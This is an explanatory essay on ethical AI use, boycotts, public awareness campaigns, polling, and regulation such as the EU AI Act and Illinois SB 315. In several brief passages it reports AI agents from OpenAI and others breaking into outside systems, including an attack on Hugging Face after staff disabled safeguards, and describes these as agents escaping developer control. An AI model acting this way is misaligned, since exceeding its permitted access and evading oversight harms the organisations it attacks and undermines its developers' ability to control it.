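Ethical use also affects the people who read, hear or rely on what a user produces, and this argument for it doesn't depend on any theory about how AI learns. The easiest habit to defend is checking AI output before passing it on, because AI assistants often misrepresent the news. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, one summary in ten contains a mistake, and each mistake wastes ten minutes of every reader's time. If the summary goes to 30 colleagues, the check saves them 30 minutes in total on average. If it goes to one colleague, the check saves only one minute, so it isn't worth doing on time saved alone. Real mistakes can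 do far more harm than this, but the number of people relying on a text is a good guide to how carefully to check it.

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. A user who discloses therefore accepts a certain loss of trust to avoid the risk of a larger one. If exposure would reduce trust twice as much as disclosure, a person who cares only about her reputation will disclose only if she thinks exposure is more likely than not.

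Disclosing AI use is another collective action problem. Everyone benefits from knowing which texts and pictures are AI-generated, but people who disclose are at a disadvantage to those who don't. A shared norm of disclosure would remove that disadvantage, even if readers still trusted AI-assisted work a little less.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), by Damon Centola and colleagues, offers some evidence on how norms take hold. The researchers paid members of online groups to agree, in pairs, on a name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, they introduced people who insisted on a different one. The group generally switched when these people made up about a quarter of it, but not when they made up less. At that threshold, two determined people might be enough to change a team of eight, but a profession of 100,000 would need 25,000.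 The threshold for admitting AI use could well be higher, because participants in the experiment lost nothing by adopting the new name once others had.

One person's example is therefore most likely to influence others in a small group. A manager or teacher can go further by requiring disclosure from everyone, so that honest people don't have to go first. Gawdat's proposal for compulsory labels would extend the same rule to a whole country, but as a system-level measure it wouldn't depend on anyone's example.

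### Refusal and boycott

Some people would rather not use AI at all, or not buy it from a particular company. They may want no part in something they think is wrong, and that reason holds whether or not the company notices. A boycott also aims to change what the company does. QuitGPT is the largest attempt so far to boycott an AI company.

Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* dates the QuitGPT campaign to early February 2026. The campaign had no central leadership and spread through Reddit, Instagram and its own websites, urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and switch to other chatbots. The first grievances were political. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* mentions donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of an OpenAI model to screen résumés.

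At the end of February, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would supply the military's classified network. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the QuitGPT campaign accused OpenAI of agreeing to "any lawful purpose", including mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The campaign recommended Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and several smaller services, and planned a protest at OpenAI's headquarters for 3 March.

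Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many subscribers it lost. TechRadar gave the organisers' early figure of 17,000 pledges and warned that it was hard to verify. By 2 March the campaign was claiming more than 1.5 million people, but this included anyone who had shared a boycott message or signed up on the website. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports a claim of 2.5 million, which also mixes cancellations with pledges and shares. *Raving Against the Machine*, from the sympathetic newsletter psstpsst, credits the campaign with over four million cancellations. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of the more than 900 million people using ChatGPT weekly at the time, although they could have made up a larger share of the minority who pay.

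Altman defended the agreement when he announced it, writing that the department had shown "a deep respect for safety". According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, QuitGPT issued a new statement after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed paperwork towards a stock market listing. The filing is poor evidence of whether the boycott affected OpenAI's dealings with the military. The campaign's success is also hard to judge because, in Farrant's account, it told users exactly what to do but named no change by OpenAI that would bring them back.

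Brayden King, who studies social movements at Northwestern University, examined boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) found that companies were more likely to give way when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation or sales were already declining. Publicity may therefore matter more than cancellations, which is encouraging for anyone whose own subscription is a negligible part of OpenAI's revenue. QuitGPT did attract media attention, but OpenAI had plenty of customers, as ChatGPT was among the fastest-growing consumer products in history. A stock market listing might make OpenAI more vulnerable, since investors deciding what to pay for shares have a reason to care about a company's reputation.

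Critics of boycotts reply that people do more good by staying involved, much as Mollick argues that AI's critics should use it. People who leave ChatGPT for Gemini or Claude are still paying a frontier developer, and may only be helping one competitor against another. Maitra and colleagues worry that campaigns about users' choices shift blame away from companies.

Mollick's point is a serious objection to giving up AI altogether, but a weak one to switching suppliers, because people can learn just as much from the new product. Helping a competitor can also be worthwhile. Anthropic reportedly risked a $200 million contract by refusing the Pentagon, and customers who moved to it for that reason made the refusal less expensive. If other developers noticed, they had slightly more reason to refuse next time.

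A customer who stays with a product has little influence over it either, beyond the thumbs-down button. She has more influence as a citizen, and she can write to her representatives whichever chatbot she pays for. Switching is slightly inconvenient. Giving up AI completely means losing practice that might help protect her job, so it needs a stronger reason than the hope that OpenAI will notice.

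## The case for raising public awareness

A customer has little influence over an AI company, but a government can order it to change course. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in November 2026 that ordinary people can push governments to do so, mainly by telling friends and colleagues candidly what worries them about AI. In his account, listeners take these worries more seriously because they trust the speaker, and some repeat them to others. As the concern spreads, AI becomes one of the few issues that decide votes. Politicians then act because they fear being blamed for a disaster that voters had warned them about.

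Experiments and polls can test whether what people say changes what others think. Whether public concern then changes laws is a separate question, which depends on elections and on how legislators respond to constituents.

### Wiblin's argument

Wiblin writes for 80,000 Hours that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast and want companies to develop it more carefully. The problem is that few of them consider the issue extremely important.

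Wiblin wants the US government to be able to stop a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He thinks AI risk has to be the country's top priority for that to happen, or perhaps its second or third. The practical side would then be fairly easy, because only a few thousand experts know how to do the work, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines that come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. If China's leaders also thought the race too dangerous, a treaty would suit both countries. In case they didn't, Wiblin lists ways to press them, from technical briefings and trade concessions to threats and, as a last resort, sabotage. Sabotaging a nuclear power's projects would itself be dangerous, and a government is unlikely to consider it for an issue that voters rank fourth or fifth.

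Raising awareness depends first on trust. People learn which opinions are reasonable by listening to intelligent people they know, so Wiblin recommends starting where one already has credibility, such as a group chat. He suggests describing how one's thinking has changed and sending a good video to anyone who has begun to worry. He also wants people to post their views repeatedly in public, because he believes somebody is paying for automated accounts on X to make support for the AI race look more common than it is. He sees these accounts every day but doesn't know who funds them, and he gives no estimate of their number. His advice would make sense even without these accounts, because people who wrongly assume their colleagues would find their fears silly keep quiet, and their silence helps persuade those colleagues that nobody else is worried.

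How far a conversation spreads depends on how many other people each speaker prompts to speak. If each prompts 0.5 people on average, one person who speaks up leads to two speakers in total, including herself. If each prompts 0.9, the total is ten. If each prompts more than one, the number keeps growing until no one willing to listen is left. Wiblin says that a cascade like this has already changed attitudes to AI and is still under way. He doesn't offer a measurement of it, and a small difference in the average would greatly change how far the conversation spreads.

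### What to say

The Center for AI Safety is an American non-profit known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its guide *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting a conversation with something everyone agrees on, such as not wanting cars to blow up, and replacing "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control". It also suggests pointing to real incidents, admitting what you don't know and asking what the other person worries about. Someone afraid of losing her job, for example, may really be afraid of losing control over her life, which is similar to worrying that humanity will lose control of AI. The guide advises against scaring people without offering any hope.

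The Center asks little of its listeners, who can write to their representatives and say that AI may affect their vote. PauseAI, a protest movement founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international halt to training the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. People who have never thought about AI risk may find this demand abrupt, but they will know exactly what to ask a politician for.

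Wiblin wants people to be as candid as PauseAI is, but he lets them choose what to ask for. He tells anyone who fears extinction to say so outright when contacting a politician, because otherwise the politician will file the message with general complaints about AI. The Center prefers to start with whatever already bothers the listener. Wiblin's approach could be right for a politician's office, which has to sort its mail, and the Center's for a conversation with a friend.

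### Experiments on AI messages

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum post from February 2025, distinguishes persuasion, which changes what people believe, from framing, which changes how much weight they give beliefs they already hold. If Wiblin is right about the majorities, campaigners mostly need framing, so they can learn less from experiments that measure only how worried people are.

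In the largest experiments on AI warnings, headlines about a possible AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions. The experiments tested a common objection to such warnings, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported the three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They published their plans in advance and recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. They worried much more about the present harms to begin with.

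This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't distract individual readers from other harms. It doesn't settle whether extinction crowds those harms out of newspapers or a legislature's timetable, where space is limited. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, so they can't show whether the extra concern would last until an election.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomes Hoes and Gilardi's results but advises against opening with extinction when the aim is public pressure. Most people expect change to be gradual, so they discount a warning that AI could get out of control within months. A story also needs someone to rescue if it is to move people to act, and listeners have no role in one where everybody dies.

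*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) supports this advice with a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and another works for a campaign agency. They understand campaigning, but they also have a professional interest in the idea that messages need redesigning. And people who say a message would move them to act don't always act.

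The two sets of results are compatible because a warning can raise concern without getting many people to act. Which message campaigners should choose depends on what they want a government to do. Suppose, for illustration, that a message about children prompts ten people in every hundred to contact a legislator, while a message about superintelligence prompts four. A campaigner who wants limits on training powerful models should choose the message about children only if more than 40% of the people who respond to it would go on to support those limits. Otherwise she may get a good law on chatbots for teenagers and nothing on superintelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that everyday worries about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance do lead to the larger worry about people losing control, because they are connected. If so, the share could be well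 above 40%.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also makes a weaker argument. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% over two years even though campaigners talked about extinction more. But concern might have fallen further without the campaigners. Millions of people also began using chatbots in those years, and many probably found them less frightening than they had expected.

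Politicians may react differently from the public. According to the same post, a team of three at ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures by warning them about extinction. A legislator in a meeting has time to hear the whole argument and some power to act on it, so she has less reason to feel helpless.

### Inevitability and blunt warnings

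The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how wording affects public opinion, has examined how Americans think about AI since 2022. In an article for The Contrarian, one of its researchers reports that people who want regulation often weaken their own case by talking as if nothing could stop AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, for example, compared the Senate to a glacier beside a rushing stream. The public tends to expect either a utopia or an apocalypse. Either expectation makes regulation seem pointless because the outcome already seems settled.

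Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), is an example. He can picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night, he thinks of the film *The Terminator*, and he says he can do nothing to control AI. A frightening message would be wasted on him because he is already frightened. Wiblin's chain is therefore missing a step, since people have to believe that something can be done before their concern turns into pressure on a government.

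FrameWorks advises campaigners to explain that people make AI products, that the makers' biases need correcting, and that policymakers have real power over the industry. It also objects to describing AI systems as if they were human. If the public thinks of the agents that attacked Hugging Face as villains, the institute argues, it will want to punish them or keep them out, when it should be asking how OpenAI was regulated. This is half right, since OpenAI staff contributed to the attack by switching off safeguards and letting the test continue after an alert, and a story about rogue robots leaves them out. But calling the agents just another product would leave out the alarming fact that they did something nobody had told them to do.

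The Contrarian article does not give the number of people FrameWorks studied or the size of any effect, so the FrameWorks finding is harder to assess than Hoes and Gilardi's. It is still plausible, because people seldom campaign for something they think is impossible.

People who favour blunt warnings argue that listeners mistake softer ones for more familiar concerns. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. If a senator can misread such a plain statement, listeners are likely to misunderstand hints about "serious risks". Those who favour bluntness also argue that people who voice their real fears make it easier for others to admit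 theirs.

A warning can be blunt without being fatalistic. PauseAI tells people that AI could kill them and what governments could do to prevent it. FrameWorks' finding is a strong reason to include the remedies but a much weaker reason to leave out the danger, although its researcher does criticise articles that ask whether AI will kill everyone. Researchers could settle the matter by giving one group an extinction warning alone and another the same warning with a specific remedy, then counting how many people in each group contact a legislator.

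### What the public wants, and how much it cares

American polls support Wiblin's claim that most people already want caution. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. It found that 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

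People agree less on what they fear. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 57% called AI bad for society. Respondents also said which dangers they considered a high risk as AI grows.

| Danger | Share calling it a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
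| Many jobs disappearing | 65% |
| People becoming unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of the country sees a high risk of extinction. That is a lot of people but still a minority, so the majority that wants caution can't want it chiefly for Wiblin's reason. Half of the respondents also said AI was good for them personally. That may help explain why concern doesn't easily become a priority, since people notice the benefits every day and read about most of the dangers in the news.

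How much people seem to care about AI depends heavily on how a pollster asks. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. That question, asked in May 2026, didn't make them choose between AI and other issues. For *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), Pew Research Center asked about 16 issues in the autumn, and 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. AI came eleventh, far behind the economy at 84% and just behind abortion and gun policy. Even 44% overstates AI's priority, because voters could call as many issues very important as they liked. Pew's percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave that answer for about eight of the 16.

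Navigator Research, a polling project whose advisers come mostly from progressive groups and trade unions, asks people to name priorities for the president and Congress. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports that 16% named AI in September 2026, more than double the share in December 2025. This is the best evidence for Wiblin's views that AI's priority can rise quickly and that it is still low. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) again described growing demand for action from the president and Congress, though AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy.

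The order of issues isn't firm either. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports research by the polling firm Blue Rose in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. In Pew's figures these four issues are within five points of each other, so a small change in wording or timing could put any of them ahead of the other three.

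In recent years, general concern about AI has changed much less than the priority people give it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports answers to a question asked since 2021. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. The one large rise came as ChatGPT became popular and prominent researchers issued their first extinction warnings, so it is hard to say which caused it. Concern then stayed flat for three years, despite plenty of campaigning. This might discourage campaigners, but it also fits Wiblin's diagnosis that most people who could be worried already are, and that how much the issue matters to them can still change.

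Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to support. In Labow's figures, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Some of their anger may also go towards local data centres. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8% like them. Local opposition can block a data centre without changing what a developer trains elsewhere, so an increase in AI's salience isn't always the kind Wiblin wants.

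### The Coxon post

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his claim that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of acting irresponsibly. He later told CNN that existing models posed no risk of extinction and that he feared systems able to improve themselves faster than people could supervise them. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* adds that he thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and that he urged other researchers not to keep their heads down just because "it's happening anyway".

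Common Dreams put Jacob Coxon's post at 153 million views within 36 hours. paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (13 September 2026) gives 169 million, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Leike was more senior, so rank can't explain the difference. Coxon's wording was starker, and he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, before any had vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His audience had also spent the summer reading about AI agents breaking into computer systems.

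Some of Coxon's former colleagues already had similar fears, and his post seems to have made it easier for them to say so in public, much as Wiblin says candour should. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who works on safety there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

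The post's effect on public opinion is much harder to determine. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) gives Navigator's baseline from December 2025. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) repeats the favourability question for 1–5 October. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) adds a question about AI's effect on society.

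| Question | Earlier | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of AI (Navigator) | 49%, December 2025 | 42% | 46% |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60%, December 2025 | No figure | 66% |
| AI a priority for government (Navigator) | Below 8%, December 2025 | 16% | No figure |
| AI will do more to hurt society (AP-NORC) | 44%, 2025 | 52% | No figure |

Most of these changes are in the direction a campaigner would hope for, but the earlier readings were taken at least nine months before the post, and a great deal happened in between. The September column may also combine people interviewed before they could have seen the post with people interviewed afterwards, because Navigator's results file is dated 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned.

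The only change in the relevant weeks was in the wrong direction. Between September and early October, the share with a favourable view of AI rose from 42% to 46% and the unfavourable share fell from 51% to 45%, a ten-point shift in the gap in AI's favour. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, as Navigator's did in December, chance alone would move the gap by more than about eight points only one time in twenty. Perhaps public alarm peaked around the September survey and then faded. People can also like a chatbot but fear what its maker will build next. Navigator found in October that even AI's heaviest users wanted more regulation, which suggests that favourability is a poor measure of what Coxon was trying to change.

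CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll taken on 16–18 September, about a week after the post. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. That is close to what Coxon was asking for, but eight in ten voters had told Fox something similar nine months earlier.

Even with perfectly timed polls, people who answered in late September could have been reacting to other events. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later disclosed further hacking incidents, according to Common Dreams. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. A few days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President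 Trump then dismissed the need for guardrails.

These events also influenced one another. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot, and the attack probably helped his post spread, so a simple comparison would credit him with some of the attack's effect. But his post may have affected what Amodei wrote, or how soon he wrote it, in which case some of the essay's effect is due to Coxon.

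A pollster who happened to be interviewing people from 6 to 11 September could get closer to an answer by comparing responses from just before the post with those from just after it. Amodei's essay wouldn't affect the comparison because it came out on 12 September. Researchers could run a cleaner test by showing Coxon's posts to a random half of a group who hadn't seen them, then asking both halves some weeks later to rank AI against prices, healthcare and immigration. Asking only whether AI worries them would mostly confirm what earlier polls had found.

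## The case that institutions must carry the burden

Much of the advice people get about AI is to change how they use it. Maitra and colleagues, who study the ethics of AI, think this advice can do harm. They wrote in November 2025, after fans turned on Taylor Swift over her alleged use of AI in a music video. They see the row as an example of a wider problem, which is that people arguing over whether a singer should have used a product pay less attention to the company that built it and the government that allows its sale.

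They argue that users shouldn't take the blame for harm that follows from how companies design AI, and that blaming users makes it harder to win the laws that would reduce that harm. A reader can accept the first claim, which is about fairness, on moral grounds alone, but the second is about consequences and needs evidence.

### How responsibility shifts to users

One proposal for reducing AI's energy use would put carbon labels on AI products so that users could pick the efficient ones. After Sam Altman said that politeness to AI wastes money and computing power, some people called on users to stop saying thank you. News reports often give AI's energy use per question or per video, which directs readers' attention to their own use. Maitra and colleagues point out that chatbots end their answers by suggesting what to ask next, which encourages the use that people are supposed to cut. They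 prefer the UN Environment Programme's proposals, such as measuring the harm, making companies disclose it, writing more efficient algorithms and running data centres on cleaner power.

If 1% of a chatbot's users cut their use in half, its electricity consumption falls by about 0.5%. If the developer's engineers make the model 10% more efficient, they save twenty times as much, provided that people don't respond by using it more. A carbon label could still do some good, because an employer choosing a chatbot for 50,000 staff might read it, and a developer that has to publish a bad figure has a reason to improve it. But most of that benefit would come from the rule requiring publication, and little from individual users acting on conscience.

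The article's second example is "AI shaming", a term it takes from Rachel McNealis for criticism of AI use as deceitful, lazy or inferior to human effort. Most press coverage of ChatGPT's effect on universities concerned cheating. Nearly half of American workers say they hide their use of AI to avoid being judged, even though AI products and much of the talk about productivity encourage them to use it. Shaming discourages people from admitting that they use AI, and admitting it already reduces their colleagues' trust in them.

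Maitra and colleagues accept that lawyers who cited cases invented by a chatbot deserved their penalties, since checking citations is part of a lawyer's job. But they object to a product that gives false answers in a confident tone and then adds a line telling users to check important information. A useful test is who could have prevented the mistake most easily. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, but few people asking a chatbot about the news have the time or means to check every sentence.

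Their case is most convincing for companion apps, which people use as friends or partners. Character.ai reminds users that the AI isn't a real person, and Replika warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". The article cites research linking these apps to significant mental health risks, particularly for young people, and adds that Replika had no effective way to verify users' ages. A warning leaves a lonely fourteen-year-old to protect himself from an app that the company could have kept him from using.

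Altman told a Senate hearing that OpenAI wants to give adults a lot of freedom and trust them to use the tool responsibly. He later announced looser restrictions on ChatGPT, including allowing erotica for verified adults. Maitra and colleagues see this as another attempt to shift the burden, which is a little unfair. Adults who use a product without trouble have a legitimate interest in keeping it, and limiting erotica to verified adults requires the kind of age check that Maitra and colleagues want from Replika. Trust becomes a problem when a company offers it in place of safeguards or extends it to children.

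They want companies to pay compensation for harm, withdraw dangerous products and design better ones, and they want legislators to change the law. They think greater AI literacy won't be enough, because people also need to question how companies and governments explain the causes of harm. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Matej Cíbik, who argues that campaigns to abolish slavery achieved more than campaigns to free slaves, because abolition campaigns directed attention to legislation and away from individual owners.

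### Individual-level and system-level measures

The same argument has a longer history outside AI. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguish measures that help individuals do better within the existing rules from measures that change the rules. They call these two ways of seeing a problem the i-frame (individual) and the s-frame (system). A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet is an individual-level measure, while a tobacco tax or smoking ban is a system-level one. By the same distinction, a notice telling AI users to check the answer is an individual-level measure, and a required audit is a system-level one.

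The boundary isn't always clear. If a company changes a default setting and hardly anyone notices, the change works much like an order, even though people could reverse it. A law can also work through individuals, as the AI literacy provision in the EU's AI Act does.

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent much of their careers on nudges, small changes in how options are presented that leave people free to choose. They now think that they and many colleagues made a mistake. They cite an analysis of 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people. The nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in studies published in academic journals. Journals' preference for striking results explained about 70% of the gap.

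Even a very effective nudge may achieve little. When Swiss energy companies put customers on a more expensive green tariff unless they objected, over 85% of households stayed on it for years. But the companies mostly reassigned existing green power to these households, so other customers' electricity became correspondingly less green. Switching chatbots for ethical reasons may likewise achieve little if the old supplier sells the same computing power to somebody else.

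Australia's pension system shows how changing the rules can increase saving. Australians once saved less for retirement than Americans. Australia then made saving nearly universal, required substantial contributions from employers and workers, and prohibited almost all early withdrawals. It is now among the countries best prepared for retirement, while half of American families have no retirement savings. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the law, but it is hard to believe that Australians simply acquired more self-control than Americans.

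Chater and Loewenstein also argue that companies promote individual-level remedies because they fear the alternative. The oil company BP popularised the personal "carbon footprint" in the 2000s, and nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004. According to the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose account Chater and Loewenstein follow, BP and its allies had earlier challenged climate science and turned to personal responsibility when that position became hard to defend. Evidence of a similar strategy among AI companies is thinner. Maitra and colleagues cite disclaimers and remarks by Altman, which could reflect either deliberate deflection or a belief that warnings help, though the effect on public debate could be the same in both cases.

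The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed 33 commentaries on the article, and CHIBE's *I-Frame, S-Frame, and the Use of Behavioral Economics in Government*, an interview with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes a divided reception. Sunstein wrote the book *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler, and both have long presented nudges as a complement to taxes and regulation. Even small effects can be worth having, since a nudge that changes what 1.4% of a million people do affects 14,000 of them, perhaps for the price of a letter. Chater and Loewenstein agree that nudges and system-level measures can work together, and they concede that system-level measures sometimes fail or backfire. They disagree with their critics mainly about whether people who are offered nudges will still demand system-level measures.

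### What governments can compel

A customer can't make an AI company answer her questions. When METR's staff investigated the Hugging Face attack, they depended on data that OpenAI chose to give them. A government can demand documents, have its own experts test a model, keep a product off the market and impose a fine. It could also require testing before release, as governments do with new medicines, or make developers pay for the damage their systems cause.

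In a hypothetical example, a developer could spend $10 million on a test that would remove a 1% chance of an accident costing other people $2 billion. The test is worth $20 million to society on average, but a developer that never has to pay for accidents would lose $10 million by running it. If the developer were fully liable, testing would save it a net $10 million on average. Liability works less well for the worst accidents, because a bankrupt company can't pay and nobody can compensate the dead. To prevent those accidents, governments need powers they can use before anything goes wrong.

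Two laws show how far such powers now extend. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the powers the European Commission has had over developers since 2 August 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require audits of frontier developers.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Illinois SB 315 |
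|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Any company offering such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Key dates | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who looks inside the company | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | A private auditor whom the developer pays |
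| Power over sales | The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market | No power to block a model for being unsafe |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who enforces it | The AI Office | The state's attorney general |

The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue up to $600 million. The largest fine it could face in Illinois, for a repeated violation, would be $3 million, or about 80 minutes of its revenue.

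### The EU's powers in use

The AI Act took effect in stages. According to the European Commission, since August 2025 developers of the most advanced models have had to notify the Commission of those models and assess and reduce their risks. For the first year, the Commission could only discuss compliance with the developers. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure.

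Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that the office is meant to use in sequence, starting with requests for documents such as summaries of training data. A developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined for that alone. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. Under a European Commission regulation, it can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, so they cover American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

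The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. A writer who suspects that a chatbot was trained on her books has no comparable way to find out.

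The summer's hacking incidents are a harder test. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of these incidents, in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

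The AI Act may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market, and the models that carried out the attack were in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The companies may challenge that reading in court. The attack also happened about three weeks before the AI Office could enforce the rules.

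The official's answer reveals an important gap in oversight of loss-of-control risks. If the rules apply only after a model has escaped, the AI Office can punish a company for a failed test but has much less say in how the company runs it. Companies do their most dangerous experiments before release, so outside supervision would be most useful then. The duty to assess risks may partly fill the gap, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment.

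### What Illinois auditors will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, less than a week before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that legislators modelled much of SB 315 on earlier laws in California and New York, neither of which requires audits.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover job losses, energy use or unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

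From 2028, each large developer must publish a framework describing how it will identify such risks and respond to them. Every year it must also hire an outside auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, and must report any significant departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, although it can remove trade secrets and security details first.

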